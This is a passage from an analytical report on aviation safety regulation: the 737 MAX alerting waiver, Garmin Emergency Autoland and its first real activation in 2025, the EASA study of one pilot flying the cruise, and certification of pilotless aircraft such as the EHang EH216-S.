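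According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress waived the deadline for the two models in December 2022 in return for improvements to the whole MAX fleet. Under the terms in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the aircraft must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which guards against a false reading from one sensor, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

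| Aircraft | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New airliner designs, if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020 | Full modern alerting system before approval |
| MAX aircraft receiving a first airworthiness certificate from October 2027 | Both improvements |
| All MAX aircraft in service from October 2029 | Both improvements, fitted to older aircraft if necessary |

The compromise is better than either side's simplest position because it improves aircraft that are already flying and keeps their cockpits alike. Its weakness is that Congress set the dates at one and three years after the MAX 10's approval, so every delay to that aircraft also postponed the improvements to the others. Airlines may now fly the older MAX models without the improvements until more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash. A fixed date for those models would have avoided this.

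### Was certification too weak, or too hard on new designs?

The House committee blamed the rules, reasoning that they are fundamentally flawed if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in five months. That argument depends on the MAX having complied, and the JATR was not sure that it had. The panel could not rule out that MCAS worked as a stall-protection system, in which case its vulnerability to a single failure would have conflicted with FAA guidance. It also could not determine how the autopilot met one current rule. Many of the necessary standards existed, but Boeing and the FAA applied them to parts of the aircraft without examining how the parts worked together.

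The opposing view is that certification encourages manufacturers to keep modifying old designs. A new design must meet every current rule, while a changed one can keep many old approvals, so each new requirement that covers only new designs makes it relatively cheaper to keep an old one. For example, the FAA approved the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 as further amendments to a certificate from 1967. Semafor quoted a Financial Times judgement that the Airbus A320 is a "generation ahead" in design.

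There is some direct evidence of this incentive. The 2013 email shows Boeing staff presenting a new function as an old one because a new function would bring more scrutiny. The MAX also kept older crew alerts that a completely new airliner could not have had. A new airframe built around larger engines might not have needed MCAS at all, though it would have contained a lot of other new software.

But certification cost was only one of Boeing's reasons for updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The company also wanted to compete quickly with the A320neo, an older Airbus design with new engines, and to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots. Easier approval of new designs would not have removed either pressure. The MAX evidence also doesn't suggest that the rules for new designs are too strict, since full compliance with the current rules on crew error and alerts would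 have made the MAX safer. If the gap between old and new designs distorts manufacturers' choices, the better remedy is to hold old designs to more of the current rules. The JATR recommended a step in that direction, asking the FAA to define when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate.

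## Emergency automatic landing in small aircraft

Emergency Autoland, made by the American aircraft electronics company Garmin, flies a small aeroplane to an airport and lands it if the pilot becomes incapacitated. Garmin designed it on the assumption that nobody on board can fly, whereas Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would correct a software fault within about four seconds.

### From the button to the runway

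A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways it can also start automatically. If the aircraft flies erratically, the autopilot steadies it and prompts the pilot, and Autoland takes over if nobody responds. If cabin pressure drops, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode first takes the aircraft to a lower altitude, and then the same check for a response follows.

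The autopilot and automatic throttle then hold the aircraft level, or climb if there is high ground nearby, while the software looks for an airport. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, explains that the software considers airports within 200 nautical miles that have a published satellite-navigation approach. It compares runway size, weather, terrain, distance and fuel, and avoids the busiest US airports. It prefers airports with a control tower, and can switch to another airport if the weather at its first choice gets worse.

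The transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, sends the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice makes a distress call on the last frequency the pilot used. After waiting 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other aircraft, it reports that the pilot is incapacitated and gives the aircraft's position, destination, runway and minutes to landing. It repeats this on the international emergency frequency and, within 12 nautical miles of the airport, on the local one. Screens in the cockpit show passengers the route and how to talk to controllers.

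Autoland can circle down to the right height before the final approach. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The aircraft stays on the runway, and the automated voice warns other pilots that it is there. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

Controllers can hear Autoland's radio messages but cannot direct it. It does not check notices of closed runways, look out for other aircraft or detect vehicles on the runway, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (2024) issued a safety notice on what controllers and pilots should consider if they encounter an aircraft using Autoland.

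### From one turboprop to twin-engine jets

A 1999 accident inspired Garmin's automatic landing system. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, both pilots stopped responding, and the jet flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that Garmin decided around 2011 to combine its navigation, speech and autopilot products into one system. Flight tests began in 2014, and the system made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016.

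The FAA and EASA worked with Garmin on certification starting in 2017. The FAA approved the first aircraft, a version of the Piper M600 turboprop, in May 2020, and two more types followed that year. The dates in the table come from Walsh's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) and AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

| Approval | Aircraft | What was new |
|---|---|---|
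| May 2020 | Piper M600/SLS | First aircraft of any kind |
| 2020 | Daher TBM 940, Cirrus Vision Jet | First jet (the Vision Jet, with one engine) |
| By early 2025 | Beechcraft King Air 200 | Retrofit to an old twin turboprop |
| 2025 | Cirrus SR series G7+ | First piston-engined aircraft |
| February 2026 | HondaJet Elite II | First twin-engine jet |
| Later in 2026 | Embraer Phenom 300EV, Pilatus PC-12 PRO, Epic E1000 AX | |
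| Expected in 2027 | Cessna Citation M2, CJ3 and CJ4 Gen3, Beechcraft Denali | |

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit. Each new type needs its own approval because the software has to control a different aeroplane. The TBM 940 test campaign included 200 automatic landings (Huber, 2020). Textron had flown more than 1,220 test hours across its three new Citation jets by October 2026, but that total covers the whole programme, not just Autoland (Ryan, 2026, *Citation Gen3 Jets Advance Toward Autoland Certification*).

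Most of the demand for autoland is for aircraft that one pilot may already fly alone. Autoland gives these aircraft a protection that the old Citation exemptions lacked, without changing the approved crew.

### Judging a system meant only for emergencies

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, using what regulators call Category III equipment. The standards require two or three of each important component, such as autopilots and radar altimeters, and specially equipped airports. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting these standards and the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failure would have put the system out of reach of most small aircraft.

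Garmin argued that Autoland should not have to be as reliable as the automatic landing systems used on ordinary flights. It takes over only after what Straub called a "post-catastrophic" event, when the flight would otherwise probably end in a crash. An automatic landing that fails one time in 20 would be unacceptable on an ordinary flight, but it would save most of the people on flights where nobody aboard could fly the aircraft.

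The FAA and EASA generally agreed and relaxed some of the standards. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which ones, or how rigorously Garmin had to develop the software. The reasoning is sound, but outsiders cannot check how far the regulators applied it.

The comparison also assumes that a crash is almost certain, which is slightly too pessimistic. In October 2024 the 78-year-old pilot of a King Air C90A had a cardiac arrest, and a passenger with no pilot's licence, helped by controllers, landed the aircraft at Bakersfield, California. The landing was safe and straight-in, according to the investigators' final report, summarised in AIN's *NTSB* (2026). Rescues like this are too rare to weaken Garmin's case much. They would matter more if Autoland often prevented them, but passengers can still talk to controllers while it is flying.

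### The 2017 rewriting of the small-aeroplane rules

Part 23 and its European equivalent, CS-23, both changed while Garmin was seeking approval. Since August 2017, Part 23 has mostly stated what a design must achieve, instead of specifying in detail what to build and how to test it. Under section 23.2600, for example, the cockpit must let pilots do their jobs without excessive concentration, skill, alertness or fatigue, and the manufacturer chooses how to show that it does. EASA made the same change in Amendment 5 of CS-23.

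The detailed requirements of Part 23 moved into industry standards, mainly those of ASTM International, whose committees include manufacturers and regulators. The FAA can accept a standard as a means of compliance. In theory this suits new technology, because a committee can revise a standard without a change in the law. The new Part 23 also sorts aeroplanes into four levels by number of passenger seats, with more demanding standards at the higher levels. Previously it relied largely on weight and engine type.

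Supporters hoped that the rewrite of the rules would make small aeroplanes safer, and cheaper to certify. It is unclear whether it has shortened approvals, and the history of Autoland does not settle the question. The M600, the TBM 940 and the Vision Jet were all versions of designs that regulators had approved before August 2017, so regulators could leave much of each aircraft under its older approval. Garmin had also made its first automatic landing before the new rules existed. The first approval came three years after 2017, and it might have come sooner or later under the old rules.

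There is little measured evidence that the reform speeds up approval, and the argument that it does rests on how the system is supposed to work. A fair test would compare the time from application to approval for similar new aeroplanes under the old and new rules, but few manufacturers have taken a completely new small aeroplane through the new process, and funding or engineering problems can delay a project under either set of rules. The FAA also accepts much of the old detailed text as one way of meeting the new objectives, so some applicants may work much as they did before.

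Some operators of small aircraft want approval for Category II approaches, in which the pilot may descend to 100 feet before seeing the runway. Where the older small-aeroplane rules (CS-23) lack a suitable requirement, EASA still adds a special condition based on the large-aeroplane rules (CS-25). A pilot supervises these approaches, but they are part of normal flying, so EASA does not give them the allowance that Autoland received.

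### The first emergency, in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft was built in 1984, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that a workshop had installed Autoland ten months before the flight. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious.

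The King Air B200's Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there safely. The crew could have taken over at any point. The company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), said they left the system on because of cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained loss of pressure and the fact that pilots cannot use only part of the system. He said they monitored it and were ready to take over.

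The radio messages caused confusion. Autoland kept falsely broadcasting that the pilot was incapacitated, and the tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio. One of the King Air's pilots spoke on the emergency frequency, but apparently could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland. The controller stopped other traffic and closed the airport, which was the right response to the information available.

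Townsley did not explain why Autoland engaged with two conscious pilots on board. According to the FAA's description, responding to the prompts after the descent should have prevented it. The pilots may have been busy with their masks, or they may have let it engage on purpose.

The FAA and NTSB opened investigations, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. In an initial statement reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers and an emergency landing system had been activated, but it gave no cause for the loss of pressure. The FAA told The Air Current that it might update training and procedures in response. The fullest account of the flight therefore comes from the operator, which had an interest in defending its crew.

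The FAA-approved flight manual for this aircraft limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". In an emergency, a captain may break almost any rule as far as safety requires, so the crew probably acted legally. But they relied on the system in a situation its safety case did not cover. Garmin had compared Autoland with a crash, whereas the alternative here was a landing in bad weather by two qualified pilots wearing masks, and nobody has tested whether Autoland was safer than that.

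The manual also left out information the crew needed to supervise Autoland, such as the fact that the system cannot abandon a landing and go around for another try. Garmin had concentrated on frightened passengers and given less thought to a conscious pilot who wanted to use the radio. This is a mild case of regulatory lag in its third sense, because regulators approved the system without examining what would happen if working pilots relied on it. The manual's prohibition did little to prevent such reliance.

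Ten months later, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported that this was still Autoland's only recorded use in a real emergency. The system had not yet landed an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated.

### Why a backup is not a replacement

A system that works only in emergencies can fail fairly often without causing many accidents, because people seldom need it. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, the limit under the 1 per cent rule, and that the flight is lost if Autoland then fails. Compare this with an aircraft that has no pilot and uses the same system on every flight, each lasting an hour:

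| How often the system fails when used | Fatal accidents with a pilot, system as backup | Fatal accidents with no pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10 hours |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 100 hours |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 1 time in 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ hours | 1 in 1 billion hours |

An automatic landing system that fails once in 1,000 uses meets the target for a backup when the pilot is incapacitated, but if it were the only pilot, its failure rate would be a million times the limit for catastrophic failures.

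The two roles also make different faults dangerous. If Autoland fails while a healthy pilot is flying, the pilot can still land. With no pilot, the same failure could destroy the aircraft. For a backup, the more worrying fault is taking over when it isn't needed, which is how MCAS caused two crashes. Suppose the 2,500 equipped aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, or 500,000 hours in total. At one incapacitation per million hours, a pilot would need Autoland about once every two years. At one false activation per 100,000 hours, it would engage wrongly five times a year, ten times as often as it was needed. A regulator therefore has to demand strong evidence against false activation even when it relaxes the standard for a successful landing.

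One successful landing in one real emergency is little evidence that the system is reliable enough to back up a pilot or replace one, since a system that worked only half the time could have done the same. The 200 test landings on the TBM 940 are more useful. If all of them succeeded and fairly represented real emergencies, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of landings fail, which would be good evidence for a backup. Test landings cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, so a replacement would need the duplicate components and detailed analysis that Garmin wanted to avoid. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for everyday use in the Cessna Caravan and designing it to meet the existing standards for automatic landing as well as those of Part 23.

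Autoland also leaves out much of a pilot's job. In Colorado, controllers cleared the runway and stopped other aircraft for one King Air. They could not do that for every arrival, so a system that replaced the pilot would have to follow controllers' instructions, avoid traffic and go around when something blocked the runway. Straub similarly told Digital Trends that today's air traffic system depends on a controller talking to a pilot.

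Removing one pilot from a crew of two falls between these cases. The equipment would still act only in rare emergencies, as Autoland does. But while the alternative to Autoland is usually a crash for an owner flying alone, an airline crew has a second pilot, who has almost always landed safely. Showing by trials alone that the equipment reaches the 999-in-1,000 success rate implied by the 1 per cent rule would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Autoland could also misclassify a confused pilot who is still pressing buttons as healthy.

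## The European study of one pilot in the cruise

Garmin's Autoland has to land the aircraft because nobody on board can. Airliner manufacturers have proposed automation that would only have to keep the aircraft flying safely until a sleeping pilot woke up and took over. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots awake at the controls, and in June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could yet show that it would be.

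### What the manufacturers wanted

EASA calls the proposal extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). The flight carries two pilots. They work together except during the cruise, when one flies while the other rests or sleeps in the cockpit or a separate rest area, and they take turns. A more ambitious idea, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would have one pilot fly an airliner from take-off to landing with no other pilot on board.

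Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA about the rules for both. The agency opened a rulemaking task, RMT.0739, to work out how the rules could allow eMCO while keeping flights at least as safe as they are today, and it commissioned the study to inform that work.

eMCO is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. EU rules limit how long a pilot may be on duty, so the longest flights carry relief pilots. If two pilots could rest in turn and work a longer day, an airline could fly without relief pilots. But Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to extend the duty limits for eMCO, and expected that without an extension airlines would pay for new equipment, procedures and training and get no economic benefit. The commercial case therefore depends on a second rule change, which the study did not assess.

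Pilots in one of the study's experiments thought that longer duty days would create a safety problem. If a flight were legal only because both pilots rested, waking a colleague early could leave the crew unable to reach the destination within the limits. The lone pilot would then have a reason to delay calling for help.

### The equipment a solo cruise would need

The manufacturers told the researchers that a solo segment could start only with the autopilot engaged, no serious equipment failure, and no expected trouble with weather or airspace. If any of these conditions changed, the lone pilot would end the segment and wake the other. The aircraft would also have to detect if the lone pilot became incapacitated, wake the resting pilot, and fly safely on its own in the meantime.

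Some of the necessary equipment exists. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, noted that Airbus has systems that descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure and that follow collision-avoidance commands without the pilot. Airbus also claims to have an autopilot that keeps working after failures that would disconnect an ordinary one. Roelen and colleagues thought an eMCO aircraft would also have to deal with an engine fire by itself. On routes over very high mountains, it would also need automatic protection against hitting the ground, unless regulators banned solo segments there.

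Detecting incapacitation is less advanced. Boeing has a monitor that displays a message if the pilots have not touched certain switches for a set time. In the early 2000s, developers built a similar monitor for Airbus to detect tired pilots. A test with 28 pilots on 28 flights showed that their use of the controls was not enough to detect tiredness, and that the system might also need to track their eyes.

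### How the researchers tested it

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the study, and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) ran the simulator experiments. The researchers described how two pilots deal with 25 situations, such as a fuel leak, a hijacking or a routine call from air traffic control, and worked out what would change if one pilot had to start handling them alone. They also surveyed European pilots in late 2023 and used 6,300 of the responses.

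*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) and *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describe the simulator experiments.

| | Airbus A320 simulator | Airbus A350 simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 5 (10 pilots) | 9 (18 pilots) |
| Main subject | Sleep, fatigue and boredom | Workload, awareness and decisions |
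| Pilot flying alone | Captain | Second pilot, in most crews a senior first officer |
| Resting pilot | Slept in the cockpit seat | Waited elsewhere in the building, awake |
| Planned solo segment | 150 minutes | 150 minutes, always cut short |
| Emergencies | Airport closure followed by an engine fire | A sick passenger on one flight, two hydraulic failures on another |

### If the lone pilot becomes incapacitated

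In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues concluded that a monitoring system should detect it about as quickly.

Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that can detect every kind of incapacitation. A heart monitor can show that a pilot's heart has stopped but reveals much less about confusion. Eye-tracking cameras can be unreliable when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes, and measuring brain activity requires sensors on the head, which pilots are unlikely to accept. EU data-protection law may also prevent airlines from collecting medical readings. A very sensitive system gives many false alarms, while a less sensitive one may raise the alarm several minutes late.

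Monitoring the pilot's use of the controls is less intrusive, but a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them for long periods in the cruise. The aircraft could instead ask the pilot to press a button regularly, as many trains do. Such devices can fail, as in a 2003 rail accident at Waterfall, Australia, where a foot pedal designed to stop the train stayed down although the driver was incapacitated.

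One manufacturer suggested regular visits by cabin crew to check on the pilot. If they came every 15 minutes, a sudden incapacitation would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a second pilot in the next seat. Cabin crew could also miss subtle signs of incapacitation, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

The risk from a delay in detecting incapacitation depends on what else goes wrong. Roelen and colleagues give a high estimate of about one sudden, complete incapacitation per million hours for pilots aged 55 to 64. If nobody noticed for 15 minutes, and an unrelated emergency needing immediate action occurred once in 10,000 hours, the two would coincide about once in 40 billion hours. That is much rarer than the limit of once in a billion hours for a catastrophic equipment failure. A slow detector might therefore be acceptable for this kind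 of incapacitation if the autopilot was reliable.

Subtle incapacitation could be a bigger problem because it may be far more common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) calculates from the survey that pilots noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If each case lasted an hour, the lone pilot would be impaired during the same emergency about once in five million hours. This is not an accident rate, because an impaired pilot may still cope, but it is frequent enough that the risk needs to be addressed.

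The survey figure is only a rough guide. Pilots chose whether to respond, and many counted tiredness as incapacitation. Of the 4,161 who described a cause clearly enough to classify, 39 per cent mentioned fatigue and 28 per cent stomach or bowel illness. A few very high answers, including one of 160 cases a year, also raised the average.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure threatens both pilots at once. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time, and Rutten and colleagues were not sure this was feasible. An automatic descent would help even if both pilots lost consciousness. Roelen and colleagues suggested the resting pilot might have to sleep in a mask.

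### Waking up in an emergency

People think less clearly just after they wake, an effect known as sleep inertia. EASA's *Duration of Sleep Inertia*, a review of earlier research done for the project, suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot woken to help in an emergency may therefore still be impaired when the emergency ends.

In the A320 experiment, the pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep, and the solo segment began at 6:30. For three crews, the researchers ended the segment early with news that the destination airport had closed, then started an engine fire three minutes later. By then, the pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had been awake for about four minutes. The other two crews completed the segment and faced the same fire 40 minutes later.

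Crews with a newly woken pilot reacted about as fast as the others. They pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took almost four minutes longer to clear the warning, largely because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step was not urgent. One of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs, successfully but with more effort.

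This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. If one of three woken pilots is unfit, the true proportion of unfit pilots could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Fischer and colleagues also pointed out that sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, and that these pilots woke from light sleep in the morning. They would probably have been groggier if woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night.

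A simple remedy is to bar the woken pilot from acting for a while. In the A350 experiment, the returning captain was supposed to only watch and catch up on the situation for 15 minutes. The captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 flights, although none had been asleep. Several pilots called a fixed wait artificial, and some wanted to judge for themselves when they were ready. But Rutten and colleagues warned that people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

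The rule is hard to follow because the captain is responsible for the flight and may be the only person who can help an overloaded colleague. A better rule might specify which simple tasks a newly woken pilot may do, such as reading out a checklist, and which decisions must wait. Rutten and colleagues asked for such guidelines.

### Two and a half hours alone

In a practice called controlled rest, one pilot takes a short nap in the seat to deal with unexpected tiredness while the other flies. Pilots took controlled rest on 46 per cent of the 239 flights that Hilditch (2020) studied at one long-haul airline. Supporters of eMCO can therefore argue that it extends something pilots already do, though the extension would be large.

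| | Controlled rest today | Proposed solo segment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Dealing with unexpected tiredness | A planned rest period |
| Length | Up to 45 minutes' rest, then 20 minutes to recover | 120 to 150 minutes |
| Where the other pilot rests | In the cockpit seat | In the cockpit or a separate rest area |

Counting the recovery time, a pilot may now be in sole charge for about 65 minutes. A 150-minute segment would more than double that, and a long flight could include several segments. Longer segments give one pilot more rest but may leave the other more tired.

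In the A320 experiment, the two pilots who rested for the full segment slept for 99 of the 130 minutes available. Afterwards, one was clearly less tired than the captain, and the other was just as tired. Four of the five captains who flew alone reported high fatigue. The two who completed the segment rated their sleepiness at 5 out of 9 at the start and 8.5 an hour and a half later. Several captains believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

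It isn't clear how much of the fatigue came from being alone. The captains had slept little, could not have coffee or snacks, and avoided moving around for fear of waking their colleague. The study also had no comparison group of two-pilot crews on the same flight. Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024) reviewed the literature for the project in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, and according to Rutten and colleagues, they found no good evidence on the effect of being alone in a cockpit for that long.

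Fischer and colleagues thought that shorter segments, with the pilots swapping roles more often, might suit night flights better. That would limit the time each pilot spent alone but would also mean more awakenings and handovers.

### Nobody to catch a mistake

Rutten and colleagues thought that equipment could do some of the second pilot's checking for predictable tasks, but not for every task and decision. They also thought that people who check their own work are likely to miss things.

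On one of the A350 flights, from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger's condition worsened, seemed to improve and then became critical, while the weather also got worse at Lisbon, the obvious place to land. One pilot, alone in the cockpit, chose Lisbon after overlooking a notice that a runway direction was closed. The closure meant landing with a strong tailwind. He discovered the mistake while explaining his plan to the captain.

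On the other flight, from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second failed when the captain returned to the cockpit. Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because an alarm sounded.

In 8 of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. The crew later changed four of those choices. This could mean that lone pilots make worse decisions, or that a first decision made in a hurry often needs revising. Experienced crews flying together also make debatable choices. After the hydraulic failures, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing distance calculations, although it was still available, which meant flying on to London, about an hour further, with two systems out of action. Niedermeier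 and Buch could not establish whether the crews had left it out deliberately.

To find out whether solo flying causes more mistakes, the researchers would have needed two-pilot crews flying the same emergencies, and many more flights. Reliably detecting a rise in serious errors from one flight in ten to one in five would take about 200 flights in each group.

The experiment shows the value of a clear rule for when to wake the other pilot. Pilots had been briefed to wake the captain at the first equipment caution, and all nine did so within three minutes of the hydraulic fault. They had no such rule for the sick passenger, and they woke the captain between about 12 and 38 minutes into the segment. Six waited until they knew they had to divert. Many said it was awkward to wake a captain for something that might turn out to be minor.

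The pilots also credited the A350's automation, which kept the autopilot working after both hydraulic failures and clearly listed the necessary actions. Several said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus. A regulator would therefore have to judge eMCO separately for each aircraft type.

### Staying in the seat

The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for the whole segment in case of sudden turbulence, unable to use the toilet or stretch. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, so a segment of two and a half hours would be too long for many of them. Illness, pregnancy or menstruation can shorten the interval. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

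A pilot flying alone who urgently needed the toilet would have to wake the resting pilot, who might then be alone at the controls while still groggy. Rutten and colleagues thought the study should treat the first pilot as incapacitated in that case. Although a toilet break is not a medical emergency, it could leave the flight without a fully alert pilot at the controls for a few minutes. A shorter single-pilot segment, or a fixed toilet break before it, would avoid most cases.

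### Bringing the crew back together

Before each solo segment, the pilots would brief each other on the aircraft, the weather and the airports where they might have to land. Afterwards, the returning pilot would need to hear what had happened. These briefings already take place when relief pilots change over on long flights, but EASA's rules do not specify what they must cover.

In the A320 experiment, a planned handover caused no particular trouble. After an unplanned one, crews said they took longer to work as a team again, because one pilot had been asleep and had missed how the situation developed. In the A350 experiment, most captains found it easy to catch up on the equipment failures from the aircraft's status screens. The screens did not show what the other pilot had been thinking, which is why explaining the plan aloud exposed the mistake about Lisbon. Rutten and colleagues recommended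 displays that summarise what has changed since the pilot left. Text messages from air traffic control would also leave a record to read.

### An earlier American experiment

NASA had already found a similar pattern in an experiment published in 2017, in which 18 airline crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator. The researchers compared normal two-pilot flying with flying with one pilot at the controls, and introduced equipment failures. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated the flight as significantly less safe, but they still overcame every failure.

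The crews' success does not show that one pilot is enough. A flight can end safely with much less margin for a second problem, and 18 crews are far too few to measure how often that margin would be too small.

### What the conclusion means

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They named three main reasons: no detection system matched a human colleague, nothing adequately replaced cross-checking, and it was unclear what a newly woken pilot could safely do. Their conclusion is limited to current cockpits and the information available. It does not prove that eMCO is more dangerous or rule out that a future aircraft could pass.

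The study's simulator experiments used only 28 pilots, all men, and most of those in the A350 flew for western European airlines. None of the pilots used equipment designed for eMCO. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to support briefings or detect incapacitation, so the researchers could not estimate how well these systems would work. If the systems are good, the study underestimates what eMCO could achieve. However, a regulator cannot give credit for equipment it hasn't seen, so a manufacturer that wants approval will eventually have to show its evidence.

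EASA defines eMCO as requiring an equivalent overall level of safety, which would let a gain in one area make up for a loss in another. An airliner that avoided collisions automatically and had better-rested pilots for the landing might be safer overall, even if an incapacitation took longer to detect. Rutten and colleagues mostly compared one-pilot and two-pilot cruise function by function, and expected each replacement to match the second pilot. This approach is cautious and easier to check, but it can rule out a design that is as safe overall as today's. To use the overall test, EASA would need estimates of how often each hazard leads to an accident with one pilot and with two, which the study did not produce.

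EASA can now use the study's list of unsolved problems to tell manufacturers what they must show. Some could already be turned into tests, such as detecting a subtle incapacitation within about 90 seconds. Others, such as replacing a second pilot's judgement about where to land, still have no agreed measure.

### Flying alone from take-off to landing

The case for SiPO is weaker because there would be no second pilot to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck noted that the equipment would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly near the ground, where a slow transfer of control is most likely to cause an accident. It might also have to prevent an incapacitated pilot from flying the aircraft into danger.

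As in the US, the main legal obstacle is the operating rule, not the design standard. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck suggested that manufacturers learn from small jets that already fly with one pilot. But an airliner accident could kill 10 to 100 times as many people, which is one reason for the two-pilot rule.

### A sensitive subject

According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the group that advised EASA during the study included Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, the airlines' association IATA, and two organisations that represent pilots' unions, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

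Criticism, especially from professional associations and unions, made EASA cautious about publicity. In September 2023 it asked the researchers to stop updating their own website and publish news only on EASA's. The project did not open a social media account or take part in outside conferences. It responded to the criticism by drafting answers to common questions, but Ferraiuolo reported in June 2025 that EASA had not yet approved them.

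The controversy probably also weakened the evidence. Fischer and colleagues advertised the A320 experiment for ten months, partly through pilots' unions, and recruited 10 of the 20 pilots they wanted. They gave the political sensitivity of eMCO as one possible reason, along with the early start and the lack of payment. With so few pilots, they had to abandon their plan for each crew to fly both versions of the test, which would have separated the effect of sleep inertia from the differences between crews. The A350 experiment, which offered each pilot 500 euros and travel expenses, recruited 18.

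## Aircraft with no pilot on board

When there is no pilot on board, equipment or people on the ground must do all of the pilot's work. Most rules for that work assume a person in the cockpit. In the US, section 91.113 of 14 CFR requires whoever operates an aircraft to watch for other aircraft and avoid them when the weather allows, and section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. A pilot on the ground can't see directly out of the aircraft and can control it only while the radio link works.

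### What the missing pilot leaves open

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) faced these gaps when it assessed the EHang EH216-S, a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries two passengers without a pilot. In February 2022 it issued special conditions for the design, which ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022) reproduces in English. China told ICAO that no country had airworthiness standards for such an aircraft.

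"Detect and avoid" systems replace the pilot's lookout, using sensors and software to find hazards and steer away from them. The EH216-S must avoid terrain, obstacles, weather beyond its limits and other unmanned aircraft that come too close. The English text of this requirement does not list crewed aircraft, which are covered only by a general duty to avoid "potential conflicts".

A remote pilot watching video is a poor substitute for one on board, because the video and the pilot's commands take time to travel. A helicopter at 120 knots and a drone at 60 knots flying head-on towards each other close at about 93 metres per second, so they get 185 metres closer during a total delay of two seconds.

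Radio links also fail, so the EH216-S's flight controls must not depend on one. If the link drops, the aircraft must reconnect automatically and handle the situation on its own until it does. The command links must have backups, and if they use commercial mobile networks, the backup must come from a different provider.

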